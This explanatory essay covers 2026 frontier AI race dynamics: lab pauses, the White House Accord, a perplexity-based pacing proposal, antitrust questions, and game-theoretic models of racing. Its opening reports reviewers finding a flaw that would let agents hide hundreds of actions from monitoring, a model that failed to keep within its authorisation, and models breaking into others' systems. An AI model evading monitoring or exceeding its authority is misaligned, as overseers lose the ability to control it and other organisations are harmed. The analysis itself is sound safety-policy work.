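The day before the disclosure, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses that an earlier pilot review had found in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

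During the pause, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving the release hurt OpenAI more visibly than the training pause did, because Astra's customers had to wait until November for an expected upgrade.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It is the only one of these steps that rivals took together, and it didn't require any of them to slow down. No Chinese company signed.

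### Whether rivals slowed down

OpenAI's September pause is a poor test of whether labs relax when a rival stops.

No leading rival announced a matching pause. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's pause, but the pause wasn't public yet, so the launch was probably not a response. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder followed in October. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But the companies must have started training most of these models long before September, so the launches can't show whether OpenAI's pause made anyone speed up or slow down.

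The pause was also too short to affect the rankings much. Eleven days of progress adds about 0.4 points on Epoch's index, far less than the uncertainty around a score. Even if OpenAI had done nothing during that time, nobody could have detected the effect in its next score.

Anthropic's delay of Mythos was longer. In October, Amodei wrote that by holding the model back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If he is right, Anthropic's rivals used the time to catch up, which they could do without speeding up their own work. He had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice, but a lab could plausibly lose months of its lead by keeping its best model from most customers for four months.

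### Anthropic delays its next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model until January to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if Anthropic hadn't made enough progress by January. He called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

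He has a point. Semafor reports that Anthropic's February policy requires a significant lead for a pause. Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI in November, so it was delaying without that lead, which is better evidence of sincerity than the essays are. But if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, it could lose six weeks in a year and still make about 1.8 times as much progress as before. The real loss should be smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

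Tech Trenches was more sceptical, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to continue. In October, the prospectus had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors, and the newsletter accepted this as a sign that Anthropic really had moved something.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it does weaken the excuse that they won't tolerate one.

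Anthropic also introduced a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. For now, Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies, and the distinction is hard to make because better ways to make a model follow instructions can also make it more useful. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

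### A measure that rivals could share

Two labs can't agree to slow down by the same amount unless they can measure how fast they are progressing. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed measuring this by log-perplexity, the score for how well a model predicts text. He wanted labs to agree on a level that none of them would go beyond until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method, in which monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The labs would then set a further limit and another milestone.

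Pachocki argued that new abilities tend to appear as this score falls, though nobody can predict which. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a conversation, and models at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. He expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37% and the 0.76 models 47%, while the range he was worried about corresponds to about 50%.

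He didn't propose a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. If the labs chose 0.70, OpenAI would reach it first among those that have published scores. Its unreleased model is already at about 0.73, so another improvement like the one from GPT-6.2 Astra would lower its score to 0.70. This makes the proposal more credible, because a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would be unlikely to choose a limit it would reach first.

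Pachocki himself listed several technical problems with the measure. The score doesn't capture gains from reasoning, so a lab could hold its score at the limit and keep advancing by other means. The score also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a tiny improvement might mean a large jump in ability.

The way a lab splits text into tokens can also distort a comparison. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one lab splits it into 250 tokens with an average score of 0.8, and the other into 200 tokens with an average of 1.0. Both totals are 200, but the first model appears better because lower scores are better. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested dividing by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. The labs would still need to use the same test text, but OpenAI's figures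 come from its own private code.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reported that no other developer initially agreed to the proposal. Microsoft then reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Microsoft could compare the two scores directly because OpenAI let it use the private test text and both companies split text in the same way, an advantage few rivals will have.

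Anthropic hadn't published a score by then. Zvi urged it to publish one, but acknowledged that the legal restrictions that follow a stock market listing might prevent it from doing so until 14 December.

### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Computing power is easier to observe than perplexity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would limit how much computation developers use in training, with inspectors tracking AI chips to check compliance. Inspectors can find a large data centre even if its owner doesn't cooperate, but they can't see a better algorithm from outside. A METR employee quoted by Zvi preferred perplexity to computing power alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of each chip.

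A lab can easily hide its perplexity scores, so a limit on them would depend on evaluators inside the company. They would need to see every large training run, including those for models the lab never plans to release. They would also have to run the test themselves, on text kept from the lab so that it couldn't train on it. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do this work, although each company can still withdraw its invitation. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law requiring such evaluators.

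### Competition law

A lab that decides alone to delay a model faces little risk under competition law, but an agreement between two labs to do so looks like two carmakers agreeing to hold back new models so that both can keep selling the old ones at full price. American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to limit what they sell.

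A safety motive may not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept a defence that competition itself was harmful. Labs that agreed to pause because racing makes AI unsafe would be making a very similar argument, though an agreement limited to a particular safety test might be easier to defend.

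Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways that companies could cooperate to reduce risks, including testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, sharing computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Testing and accident reports don't limit any company's output, so they should be easier to defend legally than a pause. But private exchanges of sensitive information can also break the law, which may be a reason to publish perplexity scores, as OpenAI did, instead of passing them to competitors.

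Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating, even if they would win it. The American competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. That year Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation was legal. Felstead proposes new guidance, or legal protection modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. In September Amodei asked for a legal waiver so that labs could cooperate before Congress passed a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Legislation would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need a deal with one another.

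### Who gains from slowing down

A leading company has an interest in persuading everyone else to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself when Amodei's own company was winning. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that large labs can afford many lawyers, so they would shape any rules written for them and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the regulators.

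One reply is that a rule for frontier models doesn't apply to a small company making videos, and that it restricts the leaders most because they reach every limit first. IFP, an American think tank, argues that slower automation of AI research needn't slow innovation overall, since there is so much to gain from spreading existing AI. It also wants policies that don't systematically disadvantage more careful companies and countries.

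How much a rule protects the leader depends on its design. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and both must wait three months after each new model before using it in research. A waits from January to April and B from April to July, so A is still three months ahead. Under a fixed limit like Pachocki's, A reaches the limit in January and stops, and B catches up in April. Amodei has proposed both kinds of rule. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would support the waiting period and oppose the fixed limit.

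Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies. If each new American model were delayed by 90 days and Chinese developers didn't wait, the lead would disappear after two to four models. This calculation overstates the loss, because a lab could keep using its staff and older models during the delay. Still, the risk of losing the lead explains why Amodei rejects a complete pause and why officials like Bessent are reluctant to accept even a partial one.

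The companies' lobbying also offers evidence about their motives. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Those efforts suggest that OpenAI was not trying to burden small competitors with paperwork. They also cast doubt on whether it wanted outsiders to check its promises, unless it objected only to having different rules in every state.

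## 2026: Economic models and an experiment on racing

A company that lobbies for limits on AI while building more capable models may sincerely want both. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a market in which firms could all gain from common limits but find it hard to slow down alone. It is one of several 2026 economic models that go beyond the 2013 racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each team decides only once how careful to be.

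### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

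Building AGI has a negative expected value once the number of firms passes a critical level, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda, who teaches at the Harris School of Public Policy, explained why in an article by the school (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

In a simplified example, three equal firms compete for a prize of $10 billion. There is a 40% chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, which would cost every firm $20 billion. Even a firm sure to win would expect to lose $2 billion (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20).

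| What happens | Expected result for one firm |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 |
| The firm races against two equal rivals | 1/3 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −$6 billion |
| The firm drops out and its rivals carry on | −0.4 × 20 = −$8 billion |

All three firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each loses less by racing than by dropping out. However, a firm would do better to drop out if that cut the risk from 40% to below 30%.

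Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that companies may support regulation because common rules relieve this pressure. That plausibly explains the calls for pacing from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the calls could also be self-serving. In the model, consolidation can also make the race safer, and an established company would have other reasons to like that conclusion.

Limits on computing power could make AGI less safe. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources also make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but more dangerous when there are more. A regulator would therefore need to know which side of the critical number the industry is on. That presumably depends on how much the companies value winning and how much safety their money buys, and nobody has measured either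 well.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete by doing something unsafe, which threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines how far the others can go along with it. The later model describes a different danger, in which firms move resources out of safety work, but together the two models show that more companies don't always mean more risk.

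### When two firms can hold each other back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, the firms can watch each other and change speed at any time.

A firm's speed ranges from 0, when it pauses, to 1, when it races. Its capability is the sum of all its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. While both firms stay at or below the threshold, there is no danger. If either goes above it, both face a hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that it hasn't already. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

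A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns a profit of

exp(a × A − b × B),

where a is larger than b and both are positive. Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. If both advance together, both profits grow.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If they pace, they rise with the threshold, so their profits grow at the rate g(a − b) without any danger. If they race, profits grow faster, at a − b, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate. With an ordinary discount rate r, and measured in multiples of current annual profit, the two plans are worth

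pacing: 1 / (r − g(a − b))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (a − b)).

Pacing is worth more when λ > (1 − g)(a − b).

With g = 0.5 and a − b = 0.04, the dividing line is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. If we measure time in years, racing makes profits grow by 4% a year instead of 2%, and a 2% annual hazard cancels the extra growth. At a discount rate of 10%, pacing is worth 12.5 years of current profit. Racing is worth 14.3 years of current profit if the annual hazard is 1%, and 11.1 years if it is 3%.

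This comparison shows which outcome both firms prefer, but they may not reach it. Pacing has to be an equilibrium for that to happen, meaning neither firm could gain by changing its plan while the other kept to its own. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the hazard, (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a. If a is 0.10 and b is 0.06, these are 2% and 5% a year.

| Annual hazard | Which plans are equilibria | Why |
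|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing | A firm gains by racing even if its rival paces |
| 2% to 5% | Racing and pacing | Each firm's best plan depends on what it expects from the other |
| Above 5% | Pacing | A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does |

A firm that races forever earns at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does, because a slower rival only helps it. So if firms earn more from joint racing than from joint pacing, neither will keep pacing, which is why the lower cutoff equals the earlier dividing line.

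The upper cutoff is higher because a firm gains less from slowing down when its rival is determined to race. It gives up as much progress as it would if both slowed down, but without the benefit of its rival making less progress.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead waits for its rival to catch up, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to deter it from waiting. In this range, a believable agreement could replace racing with pacing by changing what each firm expects of the other, without changing anyone's profits. By the same reasoning, constant talk of an unavoidable race could keep the firms racing.

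Evenly matched teams are the most dangerous case in the 2013 model, but in this one, evenly matched firms can pace each other because each would see the other speed up and could respond. Under the pacing plan, the leader may even wait for its rival to catch up.

However, the firms have to start pausing early enough. A model that is already above the safety threshold remains dangerous while its developer pauses. If safety is far behind, a pause sacrifices growth for a long time before it removes the danger, so the leader prefers to keep racing.

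A hazard low enough for firms to race can still be terrible for everyone else. If firms race forever with a hazard of 1.9% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 30 years is 43%. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted other people's losses.

The 2% figure is also based on slow growth, and frontier labs have been growing much faster. If racing added 20 percentage points a year to a company's growth instead of two, the hazard would have to exceed 20% a year before both firms preferred to pace.

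### Whether more danger makes firms careful

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all. In its model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, the first to deploy takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both equally, whoever causes it.

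Suppose there is a 40% chance of catastrophe whichever player deploys, and the prize is again $10 billion. A player who deploys first can expect 0.6 × $10 billion = $6 billion, minus 40% of the cost of the catastrophe. A player who lets the rival go first bears the same expected loss and wins nothing. Going first is therefore better by $6 billion, whether the catastrophe would cost $20 billion or $20 trillion. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite a negative expected value, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

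Whether a firm's own restraint reduces the danger is therefore crucial. It does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader that stops also stops the most advanced AI from getting further ahead of safety, but not in Tan's, where the rival will deploy something just as dangerous. A lab with a one-week lead is closer to Tan's case than one with a six-month lead.

Tan suggests making a developer liable for the harm it causes, or sharing the prize with the loser. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems are some evidence against this prediction, but most of the pauses lasted only weeks.

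### Why hidden models make pacing harder

A firm can respond to a rival only once it knows what the rival has done. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival first sees the capability at deployment.

A firm that secretly races throughout the lag gets ahead of a pacing rival by the lag multiplied by (1 − g). With a seven-month lag, like GPT-4's, and g = 0.5, a cheating firm would gain the equivalent of three and a half months of racing. Its rival could then start racing too, but the gap would never close if both firms continued at full speed.

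Whatever the lag, the firms won't pace if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can pace if it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, they can pace only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, the longest lag that allows pacing is about five months for an annual hazard of 2.1%, ten months for 2.2% and nearly five years for 3%. Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

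This is an argument for the independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, because an evaluator who reports on unreleased models shortens the lag. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the firms can benefit too, since neither can then get far ahead in secret.

Emery-Xu and colleagues base their warning about openness in close races on a model in which teams cannot later respond to one another. Openness looks more useful when firms can react to what they learn, as real labs can. But they would have to react by matching one another's restraint, and a lab that discovers it is behind might hurry instead.

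### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much difference a common speed limit might make. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They spend 5% on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control it. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a prize, and arriving early improves a lab's odds. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins 55% of the time.

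Gan compares labs that each choose their own research share with labs under a common rule that sets one share for all of them to maximise their combined payoff.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
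| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06% can still be a large amount of computing power, because the model assumes that each lab's total doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of a lab's computing power is more than all it had at the start.

Gan took the 75%, the 18 months and the number of labs from a worked example by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. The 75% is not an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, then chose the strength of the competition to make that true. The 69 months is a result of these assumptions, including the 18 months.

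Gan also ran the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%. A common rule then lowers the probability to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, though the researchers weren't asked specifically about a full-speed takeoff. If the probability is below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model makes the labs choose the assumed 50% share. Gan's numbers therefore don't apply for someone who puts the risk at 5%, though that person could still accept the reasoning.

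The common rule also serves the labs rather than society. Its calculation leaves out the patients who would wait four more years for a new drug and everyone outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm.

### Contest and externality

The labs go faster than the common rule would allow for two reasons. They compete for the prize, and a lab that speeds up creates an externality by endangering the other labs' value as well as its own.

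To compare them, Gan asks how much extra hazard a lab would accept to finish a month sooner. In the 75% scenario, finishing sooner is worth 0.25% to the lab because it gets its money earlier, and another 2.5% because it has better odds of winning the prize. The lab would accept 2.75% if it counted the damage a catastrophe would do to all three labs, but it counts only its own third, so it accepts three times as much, 8.25%. Under the common rule, the acceptable extra hazard is just 0.25%, because the losses of all three labs count and the contest adds no reason to hurry, since one of them gets the prize however fast they go.

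Because one force multiplies the other, there is no single correct way to divide the added risk between them. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the 6% reached under the common rule. If the labs first start counting one another's losses, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement.

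| Probability of catastrophe when racing | Contest's part, removed first | Contest's part, removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

In the lower-risk scenario, the externality accounts for slightly more than half of the problem on average. This matters for policy because Tan's two remedies address different forces. Sharing the prize weakens the contest, while liability makes a lab count the harm it does to others. Neither remedy would be enough if the force it doesn't address remained strong.

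### One careful lab, and the Accord

If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06% and the other two remain free to choose, they cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement the common rule would bring.

Most of that improvement comes from the careful lab now adding little danger of its own. If its rivals had ignored it completely, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%.

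Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about setting an example. The Harris School reports that, in their model, competitors should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to it. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With four labs, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than eight times what each would keep. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic's six-week delay could encourage its rivals to wait or to hurry.

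In Gan's model, the White House Accord doesn't slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's setup, because the Accord puts no limit on speed and each lab therefore gains as much as before from finishing early.

Safety measures can speed up the race. If every lab raised its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing labs would increase their research share from 50% to 75%, because going fast would be less dangerous. The probability of catastrophe would still fall, to 54%. If safety research became 25% more productive, the probability would fall to 63% if the labs kept their old speed, but they would speed up and bring it back to 66%.

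These results are weaker evidence against the Accord than they seem. Raising every lab's safety spending to 25% reduces the risk slightly more than having one lab almost stop its research. However, the Accord doesn't require such spending, and Gan doesn't try to measure how often an auditor would catch a dangerous model.

Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. However, the labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so the others can't respond if one breaks its promise. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, which is how they sustain pacing. That model also suggests that firms are more likely to slow down voluntarily when the hazard is high, and a 75% chance of catastrophe in 18 months is an average hazard of nearly 8% a month. But profits might grow so fast during a takeoff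 that racing would still be attractive.

### When complete openness slows everyone down

Gan finds that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the common rule's pace even without the rule. They would share one frontier, so no lab could get ahead. The contest would disappear because each lab would have the same chance of winning the prize however hard it worked.

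The externality would disappear too. With three labs, extra research by one would bring everybody's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and would add a third as much danger. The lab would face the same balance of benefit and danger as the whole industry, so it would choose the pace that suits the industry.

Bostrom feared that openness late in AI development would let a competitor overtake a leader that was still making its system safe. That can't happen in Gan's model, which assumes that labs share everything immediately, so they all reach each new capability at the same time and with the same safety knowledge. If even one important step stays private, a lab can win by taking that step first, and Bostrom's concern applies again.

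A delay in publishing has a similar effect. With Gan's numbers, a two-month head start would raise a lab's chance of beating two equally advanced rivals from 33% to 37%. This small gain would give every lab a reason to hurry again, but Gan doesn't calculate how much they would speed up.

Today's open-weight releases are far from this ideal of complete openness, so Gan's result doesn't show that more of them would slow the race. Complete openness would also give the findings to foreign labs, which Gan's model leaves out, and to anyone else with enough chips.

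### What people did in a laboratory race

These models assume that firms calculate what is best for them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave in a simple race. Participants, matched in 172 pairs, chose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development.

Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more right away, but it increased the player's own risk of a setback, which could happen only if the player won or tied the race. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players didn't know when it would end.

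Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data didn't support them. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it didn't.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This result held in every version of the analysis.

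The finding in the title, that people take more risks when they fall behind, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate was only just statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead taking more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

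The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a competitor. The unsafe option paid more in each round, so some people might have chosen it just as often while playing alone. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, which may be good advice, but they didn't vary that pressure.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI companies would behave the same way. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas the catastrophe in the economic models hurts everyone. The participants were individuals making quick choices for small stakes, while a lab has managers, lawyers and safety staff who can argue for months before a launch. A lab can also negotiate with rivals or ask the government for rules.

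Still, companies plausibly copy one another's risk-taking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allows for this in its clause about lowering safeguards after a careless rival's release. The experiment gives less reason to think that the company in second place will be the most reckless. A better test would make a setback hurt both players, let them communicate, and include a group that develops the same technology without a rival.
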